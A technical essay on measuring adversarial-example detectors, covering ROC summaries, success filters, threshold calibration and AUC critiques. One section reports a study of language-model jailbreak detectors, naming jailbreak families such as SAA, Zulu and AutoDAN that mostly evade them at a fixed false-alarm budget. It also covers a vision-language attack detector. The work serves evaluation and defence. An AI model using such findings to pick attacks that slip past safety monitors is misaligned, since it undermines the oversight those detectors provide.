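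The largest perturbation budgets hardly belong in the comparison. According to Carlini and colleagues, an L∞ perturbation of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable, and one of 0.5 can turn any image solid grey. MagNet's 99.0% at that size is weak evidence of how well it detects perturbations that people would overlook.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by drawing a curve for each of several perturbation sizes within the threat model. For DeepFool and other attacks without a budget, Carlini and colleagues suggest reporting the perturbation sizes, or setting a limit and counting any example beyond it as a failure.

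### The success filter

Attacks often leave the classifier's answer correct, and most evaluators drop those images from the curve. This success filter is reasonable, since an attack does no harm if the classifier still labels the image correctly, but it means that each attack's TPR is measured on a different subset of images.

Papers also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Carlini and colleagues note that many require the classifier to have labelled the original image correctly, while some require only that the label change. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, count a targeted attack as successful only if it produces the chosen label. Kalaria and colleagues report the share of images that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. For FGSM on CIFAR-10 that share was 40.0%, but the classifier had already been wrong on 8.9% of the clean images. Attacking one fixed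 set of correctly classified images removes this ambiguity and gives every attack the same number of attempts.

Suppose the evaluator attacks N such images, S of the attacks succeed, and the detector flags D of the S successful examples. Then

TPR = D/S,

undetected success rate = (S − D)/N = (S/N) · (1 − TPR).

N is the same for every attack but S is not, so the denominators can differ widely. DEEPSEC compared LLC, which takes a single step towards the classifier's least likely label, with ILLC, which repeats the step and is much stronger. It reported that LLC fooled a hardened classifier 39% of the time and ILLC only 16.3%. Carlini found that these rates covered only the samples that had fooled an undefended model, which were 134 of 1,000 for LLC and all 1,000 for ILLC.

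LLC succeeded on about 52 images and ILLC on 163. Some of the 866 discarded LLC images might have fooled the hardened classifier, so these figures don't give LLC's success rate on the full set.

The same counts can mislead someone who compares detection rates. In this invented case, one detector faces two attacks:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Images attacked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Successful examples | 1,000 | 134 |
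| Successful examples flagged | 800 | 120 |
| TPR | 80% | 90% |
| Undetected success rate | 20% | 1.4% |

Attack A gets 200 images past both the classifier and the detector, and attack B gets 14. The detector catches a larger share of B's successful examples, but most of the difference arises because B fails to fool the classifier on 866 images.

For a single attack on a single classifier, S/N is the same for every detector. The detector with the higher TPR therefore has the lower undetected success rate, and the filter does not change how the detectors rank. The two measures can give different rankings when someone compares attacks, averages over attacks, or compares detectors that protect different classifiers.

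Readers can convert one measure into the other if a paper gives the success rates, as Kalaria and colleagues do. Their detector had its lowest CIFAR-10 AUC, 0.63, on the L2 version of FGSM, which left the classifier wrong on 34.2% of images. The undetected success rate for that attack could not exceed 34.2%, even if the detector missed every example. The detector had a higher AUC, 0.78, on PGD, but PGD left the classifier wrong on 99.2% of images. PGD's undetected success rate is therefore above 34.2% at any threshold where the detector catches less than about 65% of its examples.

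### An impossible order of AUCs

The success filter can also produce results that look like mistakes. Granese and colleagues ran PGD with four objectives: the cross-entropy loss, the Gini impurity, and two measures of how far the classifier's output moves from its output on the original image (the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Fisher-Rao distance). They computed an AUC for each objective alone and another for all four together. For the combined AUC, they counted an image as detected only if the detector flagged every successful example made from it.

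Under the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing had an average AUC of 75.4% when it had to catch all four attacks and 73.5% when it had to catch only the Gini attack. The four-attack AUC was also higher at each of the seven budgets. The two figures must come from different sets of images, because catching all four attacks on the same images cannot be easier than catching one of them.

Granese and colleagues explain that the Gini test and the joint test use different images. If the Gini attack fails on an image but the other three attacks succeed, the Gini test excludes that image. The joint test keeps it, and the detector counts as fully correct on it if it flags the other three examples.

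The attacks' success rates support this explanation. At a budget of 40, the cross-entropy attack fooled the classifier on 95% of images and the Gini attack on 70%, so at least 25% of images could be in the joint test without a successful Gini example. Given the earlier AUCs for this budget, a mixture of 70 images with Gini examples (AUC 71.4%) and 25 with cross-entropy examples (AUC 99.0%) would have an AUC of 78.7%. The reported joint AUC was somewhat lower, at 74.6%, as expected, since the detector also had to catch the other attacks on the 70 images.

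The evaluator could restrict every test to images on which all four attacks succeed, but the Fisher-Rao attack succeeds on only 54% of images at this budget, so the test would lose nearly half of them and keep those that are easiest to attack. The undetected success rate solves the problem without discarding any images. At a given threshold, an attacker who can choose among all four attacks succeeds undetected on every image where the Gini attack does, so the joint rate cannot be lower than the Gini rate.

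### Failed attacks

Detecting a failed attack can still be useful because it may expose an attacker who is still searching for an image that works. Xu and colleagues therefore reported separate rates for successful, failed and legitimate inputs. On CIFAR-10, their best feature-squeezing detector flagged 84.53% of successful examples, 22.22% of failed ones and 4.93% of legitimate images. They left failed examples out of the AUC because it was unclear how the detector should classify them.

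The rate for failed examples is probably very imprecise. The test half of the CIFAR-10 data contained only about 550 attacked images, and most of those attacks succeeded. The rates for the three datasets were 20.00%, 22.22% and 25.00%, which match 1/5, 2/9 and 1/4, as one would expect if each rate came from only a handful of images.

Counting failed examples as positives can change the gap between detectors. At an FPR of 0.40% on MNIST, MagNet flagged 95.61% of successful examples and feature squeezing flagged 78.75%. With the failed examples included, the rates were 91.77% and 69.08%, and MagNet's lead grew from 17 to 23 percentage points. Feature squeezing probably lost more because it relies on a change in the classifier's prediction, which tends to be small when the attack has failed.

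Failed examples do not belong among the negatives either, because flagging an attempted attack would then count as a false alarm. Reporting them separately, along with how many there are, avoids both problems.

### Clean and noisy inputs

The clean set should resemble the unattacked inputs the detector will receive in use, including those the classifier gets wrong. Leaving these out can make the FPR look too low. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 8.9% of clean images, as Kalaria and colleagues' classifier did on CIFAR-10, and a detector flags half of those images but only 2% of the rest. Its FPR is 2% on the correctly classified images and 6.3% on the whole set. The positives can still be limited to attacked versions of images the classifier originally got right.

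It is harder to decide whether noisy images belong among the negatives, where Ma and colleagues put them. Carlini and colleagues observe that some applications can refuse very noisy inputs, while others must still classify them.

Kalaria and colleagues tested noisy images as a separate group. They added random noise to every pixel, which raised the classifier's error on MNIST only from 2.2% to 2.3%. They then computed each detector's AUC for noisy images against clean ones, which should be about 0.5 if the noise doesn't affect the detector. Their own detector and one based on Defense-GAN both scored 0.52, MagNet scored 0.61 and PuVAE scored 0.72.

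PuVAE separated images with harmless noise from clean images better than it separated adversarial examples made with the L2 version of FGSM, for which its AUC was 0.60. PuVAE's designers built it to remove perturbations, and Kalaria and colleagues turned it into a detector by using its reconstruction error as a score, so the result is not a fair test of its original purpose. It still shows that a high AUC on adversarial examples, such as PuVAE's 0.96 on the L∞ version of FGSM, could partly reflect sensitivity to any disturbance.

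Noise can change the false-alarm rate even when the AUC for clean versus noisy images is 0.5. Suppose the detector's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 on both sets, with a standard deviation of 1 on clean images and 2 on noisy ones. The AUC is then exactly 0.5, but a threshold that flags 5% of clean images flags 21% of noisy ones. The evaluator should therefore report the share of noisy images flagged at the operating threshold, separately from the FPR on ordinary images. Combining the two rates would require guessing how common noise will be.

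### Separate data for fitting, calibration and testing

Fitting a detector, calibrating its threshold and testing it require three separate sets of images. Fitting includes choosing settings, such as the number of neighbours in LID or the filters in feature squeezing. The threshold is set on clean images from the calibration set, and the reported rates are measured on the test set. The clean, noisy and adversarial versions of an image should all stay in the same set. Otherwise the test set may contain other versions of images used for fitting or calibration.

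Xu and colleagues split their images evenly into a training set and a test set. They set the threshold using only the legitimate training images, aiming for an FPR of at most 5%. On the ImageNet test set, the FPR was 8.33%. They could not have found this excess by checking the threshold on the images used to set it.

They tried several combinations of filters and kept the one with the best detection rates across all attacks, apparently judging them on the same test half that supplied the published rates. The published rate of 84.53% on CIFAR-10 is therefore probably somewhat too high. Choosing the filters on a third set of images would have prevented this.

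Detectors should also be tested on attacks that were not used to train them, as Carlini and colleagues advise. NSS had an AUC of 88.5% on PGD and closely related attacks at the perturbation budget used in training, but only 57.0% on DeepFool.

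## Setting one threshold without knowing the attack

An operator can set a detector's threshold before any attack arrives, because the FPR depends only on clean inputs. The usual procedure starts with a budget α, the share of clean inputs that the operator is willing to flag. The evaluator scores a held-out set C of clean inputs and sets the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of those scores:

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C}).

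With 1,000 clean inputs and an FPR limit of 5%, τ is the 950th score in ascending order, and at most 50 of the inputs exceed it. The evaluator then keeps τ fixed, reports the TPR for every attack at that value, and measures the FPR on clean inputs not used to choose τ.

The allowed false positive rate (FPR) should depend on how many false alarms the operator can handle. A service that receives a million clean inputs a day would raise 50,000 false alarms at an FPR of 5% and 10,000 at 1%. Lowering the FPR also reduces detections. When Xu and colleagues lowered feature squeezing's FPR on CIFAR-10 from 4.93% to 1.28% to match MagNet's, its detection rate fell from 84.5% to 61.9%, compared with 50.5% for MagNet.

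### Feature squeezing with a frozen threshold

As mentioned earlier, Xu and colleagues set their threshold to allow false alarms on at most 5% of legitimate images. They also considered the threshold with the highest accuracy on their training data, but rejected it because most real inputs are benign, so even an accurate detector can raise too many false alarms.

On CIFAR-10, that threshold was 1.1402 on a score from 0 to 2. All the detection rates below use it. Where an attack has two rates, each is for a different target class.

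| Attack | Successful examples flagged |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.8% |
| BIM | 55.0% |
| DeepFool | 77.4% |
| JSMA | 83.7%, 88.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 98.1%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 98.1%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 100%, 100% |

The overall rate of 84.5% does not show the failure on FGSM. Xu and colleagues suspect that their filters cannot remove the larger perturbations that FGSM and BIM make.

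They also list the best single filter for each attack, which they call unrealistically optimistic because an operator would have to know the attack to choose it. On ImageNet, the best filter for one version of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack caught 95.7% of adversarial examples, while the combined detector, which takes the highest score from three filters, caught 91.5%. Taking the highest score also raises the scores of clean images, so the combined detector needs a higher threshold to keep the same false positive rate.

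A threshold value means little outside the detector it was set for. With the same 5% limit on false positives, detectors that reduce images to one bit per colour channel needed thresholds of 0.0005 on MNIST and 1.9997 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST detector caught 90.3% of successful adversarial examples, and the CIFAR-10 detector caught 1.3%.

### A sparse-autoencoder detector

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) applies the same rule to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Its detector, SAEgis, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct the model's internal activations from a few active features, here 64 out of 32,768.

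The detector uses the 256 of these features that responded most strongly to the attack in a sample of 800 clean and 100 attacked images. Its score is the number of those 256 that are active, averaged over the parts of the image that the model processes separately. The threshold is set at α = 0.02 using another 100 clean images.

In the test below, the researchers selected the features using SSA-CWA, an older attack, and also tested the detector on two newer ones. One version of the detector uses a single layer of the model, and the other averages the scores from three layers. Every rate comes from 100 images.

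| Images | Layers | TPR, SSA-CWA | TPR, M-Attack | TPR, FOA-Attack | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 | 1 | 98% | 35% | 37% | 3% |
| NIPS17 | 3 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 0% |
| LLaVA | 1 | 99% | 58% | 56% | 2% |
| LLaVA | 3 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Medical | 1 | 88% | 30% | 28% | 1% |
| Medical | 3 | 92% | 90% | 91% | 2% |

The paper reports precision, the share of flagged images that were adversarial, instead of the FPR. The FPR can be calculated from the precision and the number of detections. For example, 98 detections at a precision of 97.0% imply three false alarms among the 100 clean images, an FPR of 3%. In each row, the number of false alarms is the same for all three attacks, as expected when the attacks share a threshold.

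The three-layer detector works almost as well on the new attacks as on the one that supplied its features, but the single-layer detector does not. With features selected from M-Attack images instead, the single-layer detector caught 95% of M-Attack's examples on NIPS17. The new features made it a different detector, so it also raised one false alarm instead of three. Setting the threshold on clean data doesn't remove the attack's influence on the score.

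### Two standard deviations

Some researchers set the threshold with a rule of thumb instead of the quantile. The detector in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) adds random noise to a medical image and measures how far the classifier's prediction moves. Its threshold is twice the standard deviation of that movement on clean images.

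If the movements follow a normal distribution centred on zero, about 5% of clean images exceed the threshold in either direction. For other distributions centred on zero, the share can be as high as 25%. Setting the threshold at an empirical quantile requires no assumption about the distribution's shape.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska treat their rule as an approximation and think it is best to choose the threshold by hand for each model. If the person choosing it uses attacked images to find a value that separates them well from clean ones, the threshold again depends on the attack.

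Their results also suggest that the attacks were not all tested under exactly the same conditions. For one classifier of chest X-rays, the FPR was 5.2% in the FGSM test, 4.0% for BIM, 3.5% for PGD and 2.0% for DeepFool. With a fixed threshold and a fixed clean set, these four rates would be equal, so an FPR that changes from attack to attack is a warning sign in any comparison. Fresh random noise in each test could explain part of the difference, but the 624 test images produced about 32 false alarms in the FGSM test and about 12 in the DeepFool test.

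### The best threshold for each attack

Lee and colleagues' "detection accuracy" uses the most accurate threshold for each attack. In the two-attack example, this gave 93% on attack A and 69% on attack B, but no single threshold gives both. A threshold of about 1.05 has the highest average accuracy, with 91.4% on A and 66.6% on B, at an FPR of 14.6%. The threshold for the 5% FPR budget, 1.645, gives 93.1% on A and 60.5% on B.

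Choosing the threshold on the test data also inflates the result for a single attack, because some threshold will fit the accidents of the sample. Suppose a detector assigns scores at random to n clean and n adversarial inputs. Its true accuracy is 50% at every threshold, but the best accuracy on the sample has an expected value of

1/2 + (1/4n) · (4ⁿ / C(2n, n) − 1),

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. This comes to 55.8% for n = 50 and 51.4% for n = 1,000. A threshold chosen on separate data would give 50% on average.

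### Thresholds from separate adversarial examples

An evaluator can avoid the second kind of inflation and still use adversarial examples to choose the threshold. In *WaveGuard*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) did this for attacks on speech recognition. Their detector transcribes a recording before and after transforming it, for example by reducing its sampling rate, and flags the recording if the two transcriptions differ too much.

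The researchers set aside 50 recordings that were not in the 100-recording test set and made an adversarial copy of each with every attack. For each transformation and each speech recognizer, they chose the threshold with the best accuracy on this data. They kept the same thresholds when they later tested adaptive attacks, so the detector was not tuned to those attacks.

The detector used one threshold for two attacks on the DeepSpeech recognizer. The first attack makes the recognizer output a phrase the attacker chooses, and the second adds the same disturbance to any recording to spoil its transcription. With the sampling-rate transformation, the detector's accuracy was 100% on the first attack and 88% on the second. With a transformation that models the human vocal tract, it was 100% and 83%.

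These accuracies are for usable thresholds, but a different mix of attacks in the separate data could have changed those thresholds. The procedure also puts no limit on the FPR. Hussain and colleagues note that a speech system for the public needs an extremely low FPR, because legitimate commands far outnumber attacks.

Another option is to show the result at every threshold. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, plotted their detector's accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the threshold for several attacks. The detector slides a dark square across the image, measures the classifier's uncertainty at each position, and averages the results. Because the score is computed the same way for every attack, a vertical line through the plot gives the accuracies at one common threshold. Reading each curve at its peak would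 instead choose a separate threshold for each attack.

Their default threshold is 0.1, but keeping the threshold the same does not guarantee the same FPR. Li and colleagues tested classifiers of different accuracy and suggest that clean images score high when the classifier has not learned to recognize them well. A threshold of 0.1 could therefore produce more false alarms with a weaker classifier.

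### When the clean inputs change

A threshold set on clean data keeps its intended false positive rate only if later clean inputs resemble the calibration set. If clean scores follow N(0, 1), a threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of clean inputs. If the mean rises to 0.5, the same threshold flags 12.6%, and if it rises to 1, it flags 25.9%. An ROC curve based on the original clean set does not show this increase.

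SAEgis shows how large the error can be. The researchers selected features and set the threshold on the LLaVA photographs, then tested the single-layer detector on medical images. With features from SSA-CWA, its precision was 69.1% and its TPR 92%, which implies false alarms on about 41 of 100 clean images instead of two. With features from M-Attack, the scores of the medical images shifted down instead. The detector raised only one false alarm, but its TPR fell from 86% on photographs to 66%.

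The three-layer version was more stable but still exceeded its 2% FPR limit in several tests. The published precision implies an FPR of 22% on NIPS17 after the researchers fitted it to medical images and FOA-Attack. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls* claims that the quantile ensures an FPR of at most α, but this is guaranteed only for the images used to set the threshold.

### Curated prompts and real prompts

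The most detailed evidence on calibration comes from text prompts rather than perturbed images. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model produce content it would normally refuse. The attackers in the study did not adapt their prompts to the detectors.

The researchers tested four detectors that look inside the language model:

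- MTK compares a prompt's internal representation with 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts.
- GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients with those of safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states.
- A linear probe applies logistic regression to the hidden states.

They added a fifth detector, windowed perplexity, which flags unusual sequences of words or symbols. They ran all five with four older chat models and twelve families of jailbreaks.

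Each threshold was first set to allow a 5% false positive rate (FPR) on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. The table gives each threshold's FPR on 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
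| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's FPR was 2.3 to 5.4 times the budget. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could plausibly raise an FPR to about 9%, but most of the results are higher. On WildChat, a second collection of real prompts, the FPR exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model.

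A likely cause of the gap is that Dolly supplied both the calibration prompts and 300 of the benign reference prompts for MTK and the linear probe. Tehabsim and colleagues removed exact duplicates from the calibration set, but the remaining Dolly prompts still had lower scores than real prompts, which made the threshold too low. The number of calibration prompts does not explain the gap, because MTK's FPR was lower when they calibrated it on equally small samples from ToxicChat than with Dolly. Calibration data should therefore be separate from the data used to fit the detector and come from a different source.

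### Detection after recalibration

Tehabsim and colleagues then set the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and measured the FPR on 500 others. MTK's FPR was now between 3.2% and 5.4%. Its average TPR over the twelve families was 57.0% on Llama-2, 74.2% on Llama-3, 60.8% on Mistral and 55.4% on Vicuna.

Some of the detection rates at the Dolly thresholds were inflated by false alarms beyond the budget. Recalibration cut the linear probe's average TPR on Llama-2 from 95.4% to 70.5%, and GradSafe's on Mistral from 75.4% to 35.0%. HiddenDetect on Mistral had raised fewer false alarms than the budget allowed, and its TPR rose from 3.7% to 9.4%.

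These TPRs include all attack prompts, whether or not the language model produced anything harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues did not filter out failed attacks because a manual check showed that the available labels for harmful output were unreliable.

MTK's averages also conceal families that it almost entirely missed. In seven combinations of family and language model, its AUC was at least 0.85 but its TPR was below 20%:

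| Language model | Jailbreak family | AUC | TPR at 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | SAA | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Llama-2 | Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Llama-3 | SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Mistral | AutoDAN | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| Mistral | DrAttack | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| Vicuna | SAA | 0.850 | 2.6% |
| Vicuna | Zulu | 0.866 | 10.8% |

By comparison, MTK caught 76.8% of the PAIR family on Llama-2, even though its AUC was slightly lower for that family (0.936) than for SAA.

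MTK catches few SAA prompts on Llama-2, despite an AUC of 0.942, because their scores are tightly clustered just below the threshold. If every prompt in an attack family had the same score, higher than 94% of the benign scores, the AUC would be 0.94, but the detector would catch none of the prompts at an FPR below 6% and all of them above it. The real curve is close to this extreme, with MTK's TPR on SAA rising from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR goes from 5.4% to 7.6%. If the benign and SAA scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.942 would correspond to a TPR of about 72% at an FPR of 5%.

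The SAA prompts all contained the same request, so Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the test with 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna, so its misses were not limited to one request.

The other detectors had similar gaps. The four internal detectors were each paired with four language models, and in 11 of the 16 pairings, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20%. At a 1% budget, no internal detector had an average TPR above 41.6%. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average AUC, 0.962, but its average TPR fell from 74.2% at the 5% budget to 17.4% at 1%.

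### Attacks among the reference data

Tehabsim and colleagues also changed MTK's reference prompts, recalibrating the threshold each time. On Llama-3, replacing 200 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA raised the TPR on SAA from 0.2% to 100% but lowered the average TPR on the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same replacement lowered the TPR on SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average on the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

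On Mistral, randomly redrawing the reference prompts was enough to move the TPR on a fixed set of SAA prompts anywhere between 0% and 100%. Papers that calibrate on clean data should therefore also report which attacks, if any, influenced the score.

### Choosing the calibration data

When a detector will face several kinds of unattacked input, an evaluator can calculate a threshold for each kind and use the highest, which keeps the FPR within the budget on all of them. In the two-attack example, the evaluator would use the slightly noisy images' threshold of 2.145 for the clean images too. This lowers the FPR on the clean images from 5% to 1.6%, but it also lowers the TPR on attack A from 91% to 80% and halves the TPR on attack B, as before.

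Real traffic is the most relevant source of calibration data, but it may already contain attacks. If a share π of the calibration inputs are attacks that all score above the threshold, the true FPR is (α − π)/(1 − π) instead of the budgeted α. With 1% attacks, a 5% budget gives an FPR of 4.0%, which does little harm. A 1% budget gives an FPR of zero, because the threshold ends up above every clean score in the calibration set. Evaluators therefore have to check more carefully that the calibration inputs are clean when the budget is low.

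## Reducing one ROC curve to one number

A detector with a fixed threshold has one TPR for each attack, and an evaluator can report that. An evaluator who doesn't know which threshold readers will use may prefer to summarize the curve, or part of it, in a single number. Different summaries measure different things and can rank the same two detectors in opposite orders.

### Four summaries and their questions

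- **AUC:** How often does a random adversarial example outscore a random clean input?
- **Partial AUC:** What share of the examples does the detector catch on average if the operator's FPR limit lies somewhere between 0 and α? This is the area under the curve up to an FPR of α, divided by α.
- **TPR at a fixed FPR:** What share does the detector catch if the operator accepts false alarms on, say, 1% of clean inputs?
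- **FPR at 95% TPR:** What share of clean inputs must the operator flag to catch 95% of the examples from this attack?

In the two-attack example, where scores average 0 on clean inputs, 3 on attack A and 1 on attack B, the summaries are:

| Summary | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.983 | 0.760 |
| Partial AUC up to 5% FPR, as a mean TPR | 81% | 16% |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 91% | 26% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 75% | 9% |
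| FPR at 95% TPR | 8.8% | 74% |

Without the division by α, the partial AUC for attack A is 0.041 out of a possible 0.05. A reader who sees only "0.041" could mistake a good result for a terrible one, so the evaluator should give α and say whether the partial AUC has been divided by it.

### FPR at 95% TPR changes the threshold

To find the FPR at 95% TPR, the evaluator sets the threshold so that 95% of the adversarial scores exceed it. That threshold depends on the attack. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, it lies 1.645 below the attack's mean score, at 1.355 for attack A and −0.645 for attack B. The FPRs of 8.8% and 74% therefore come from two different thresholds. An operator who chose 1.355 would catch 95% of attack A but only 36% of attack B.

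The TPR at a fixed FPR avoids this problem here, because the clean set and scoring function are the same for both attacks. The threshold for both is 1.645 at 5% FPR and 2.326 at 1% FPR.

A detector's highest FPR at 95% TPR is still useful in practice, because it is the false-alarm rate an operator must accept to catch at least 95% of each attack tested. At a threshold of −0.645, the detector catches 95% of attack B and nearly all of attack A, with an FPR of 74%. The lower FPR of 41% is not enough for an operator who may face either attack, because the detector then catches only 78% of attack B. The average of the two FPRs is also too low to reach 95% on both attacks.

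### Crossing curves

If one detector's curve lies above another's everywhere, all four summaries rank it first. They can disagree when the curves cross.

Suppose two detectors face the same attack. Detector 1 gives adversarial examples scores that follow N(1.5, 1), compared with N(0, 1) for clean inputs. Detector 2 gives 60% of the adversarial examples higher scores than any clean input and can't tell the other 40% from clean inputs at all. Their curves are

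ROC₁(u) = Φ(1.5 + Φ⁻¹(u)), ROC₂(u) = 0.6 + 0.4u.

| Summary | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Partial AUC up to 5% FPR, as a mean TPR | 30% | 61% |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 44% | 62% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 20% | 60% |
| FPR at 95% TPR | 56% | 87.5% |

The curves cross at an FPR of about 13.5%, where each detector catches about 65% of the examples. Detector 2 is better at lower FPRs and Detector 1 at higher ones. Detector 1 has the higher AUC because most of the horizontal axis lies to the right of the crossing. Detector 2 has the higher partial AUC for any upper FPR limit below about 38%.

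An operator who can tolerate false alarms on 1% of clean inputs should choose Detector 2, which catches three times as many attacks. Detector 1 is better at a TPR of 95%, but it then flags 56% of clean inputs, which would make sense only if checking a flagged input took almost no effort.

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, expects crossing ROC curves to be common, because researchers often improve a classifier in small steps and then compare versions with similar curves. He cites a comparison of classifiers on ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier that dominated the others. The curves of adversarial-example detectors can cross too. On FGSM, the version of ML-LOO that Yang and colleagues trained on Carlini-Wagner examples had the highest AUC but the lowest TPR at 5% FPR, so its curve must cross the others.

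### Rare attacks

The FPR and the TPR do not depend on how common attacks are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. If a share π of all inputs are adversarial, the share of alarms that are real, called the precision, is

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

Suppose one input in 1,000 is adversarial and the detector has a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 5%. Among a million inputs, it flags 900 of the 1,000 attacks and 49,950 of the 999,000 clean inputs, so only 1.8% of the alarms are real. If the TPR stayed at 90%, lowering the FPR to 1% would raise the precision to 8.3%, and the FPR would have to fall to 0.09% for half the alarms to be real. When attacks are rare, the far left of the ROC curve therefore matters most, but it contributes very little to the AUC.

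The precision-recall curve plots precision against the TPR. One task can look easier than another by AUC but harder by the area under this curve (AUPR). Against the iterative attack, Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector had a slightly higher AUC on CIFAR-10 than on Tiny-ImageNet, but its AUPR was lower on CIFAR-10 (91.2%) than on Tiny-ImageNet (93.5%).

The AUPR depends on the share of adversarial inputs in the test set. A detector that scores at random has an expected AUPR close to that share, which was 50% in Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests and would be 0.1% with one attack per 1,000 inputs. An AUPR from a balanced test set therefore does not show how well the detector would do when attacks are rare. A reader who has the TPR and FPR at a threshold can calculate the precision for any attack rate, which is useful because the attacker decides how often to attack.

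### The 1% recommendation

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, advise researchers to report at least the TPR at 1% FPR, and preferably the whole ROC curve. They were objecting to papers that reported only accuracy. A detector with 60% accuracy, they point out, can be very useful or useless. On equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, for example, a detector reaches 60% if it catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms, and also if it catches every attack but flags 80% of clean inputs.

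In their own tests, Carlini and Wagner trained neural networks to recognize adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% of a strong fixed attack's examples required an FPR of 40%, which they considered a failure. On a balanced test set, that operating point has an accuracy of 65%, higher than that of the potentially useful detector in the previous paragraph.

Reporting the TPR at 1% FPR also lets readers compare papers that use different operating thresholds. But 1% is only a convention. It is too high for a busy service that can't review so many false alarms, and it may be needlessly strict where a flagged input only triggers a quick second check. An evaluator can report the TPR at 1% FPR for comparison with other papers, and also at an FPR that suits the application.

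### Hand's objection to the AUC

Hand argues that the AUC weights the two kinds of error differently for each classifier, which he considers a deeper fault than its failure to reveal crossing curves.

Suppose a false alarm costs c and a missed attack costs 1 − c, with c between 0 and 1. At threshold t, the average cost per input is

c(1 − π) · FPR(t) + (1 − c)π · (1 − TPR(t)).

The best threshold for a given c is the score at which a fraction c of the inputs with that score are adversarial. At that score, flagging an input and letting it through have the same expected loss.

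An evaluator who doesn't know c can average the lowest achievable cost over a range of values, which requires deciding how much weight each value gets. Hand showed that one particular weighting produces the AUC. Let f₀ and f₁ be the densities of the clean and adversarial scores, and weight each threshold by its density in the whole mix of inputs, f = (1 − π)f₀ + πf₁. At the best threshold for c, cf = πf₁ and (1 − c)f = (1 − π)f₀. The average cost becomes

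π(1 − π) · [∫ f₁(t) FPR(t) dt + ∫ f₀(t)(1 − TPR(t)) dt] = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC),

because each integral is the chance that a random clean input outscores a random adversarial example.

The weights on c thus come from the detector's own scores. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, Detector 1's AUC spreads the weight smoothly and symmetrically around c = 1/2. Detector 2's AUC puts 70% of the weight on c = 2/7, where a missed attack counts 2.5 times as much as a false alarm, and the other 30% on c = 1, where missed attacks don't count at all. Hand likens comparing classifiers by AUC to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers.

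The weights also differ between attacks on the same detector. In the two-attack example, 79% of the weight for attack A falls on cases in which one error is more than nine times as serious as the other, compared with 5% for attack B. Yet how serious a false alarm is shouldn't depend on which attack the evaluator is testing.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. The default weights are proportional to c(1 − c), so they are largest when c is near 1/2. H ranges from 0, for no separation between the classes, to 1, for perfect separation. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, H is 0.41 for Detector 1 and 0.45 for Detector 2, so Detector 2 ranks higher, the reverse of their order by AUC.

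### Averaging over other thresholds

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's result depends on assuming the operator always chooses the best threshold for the costs. They consider this assumption too optimistic, because a threshold that is best on one set of data may not be best on the next.

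They instead give every value of c equal weight and choose the threshold separately, by picking an input at random and using its score. If the two costs add up to 2, averaging over c turns the expected cost into the ordinary error rate. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, the expected error rate is

1/4 + (1 − AUC)/2.

If the threshold is the score of a random clean input, the detector on average flags half of the clean inputs and misses a fraction 1 − AUC of the adversarial examples. If the threshold is instead the score of a random adversarial example, the detector on average flags a fraction 1 − AUC of the clean inputs and misses half of the adversarial examples. The formula uses the same distribution of costs for every detector, so Hand's inconsistency disappears.

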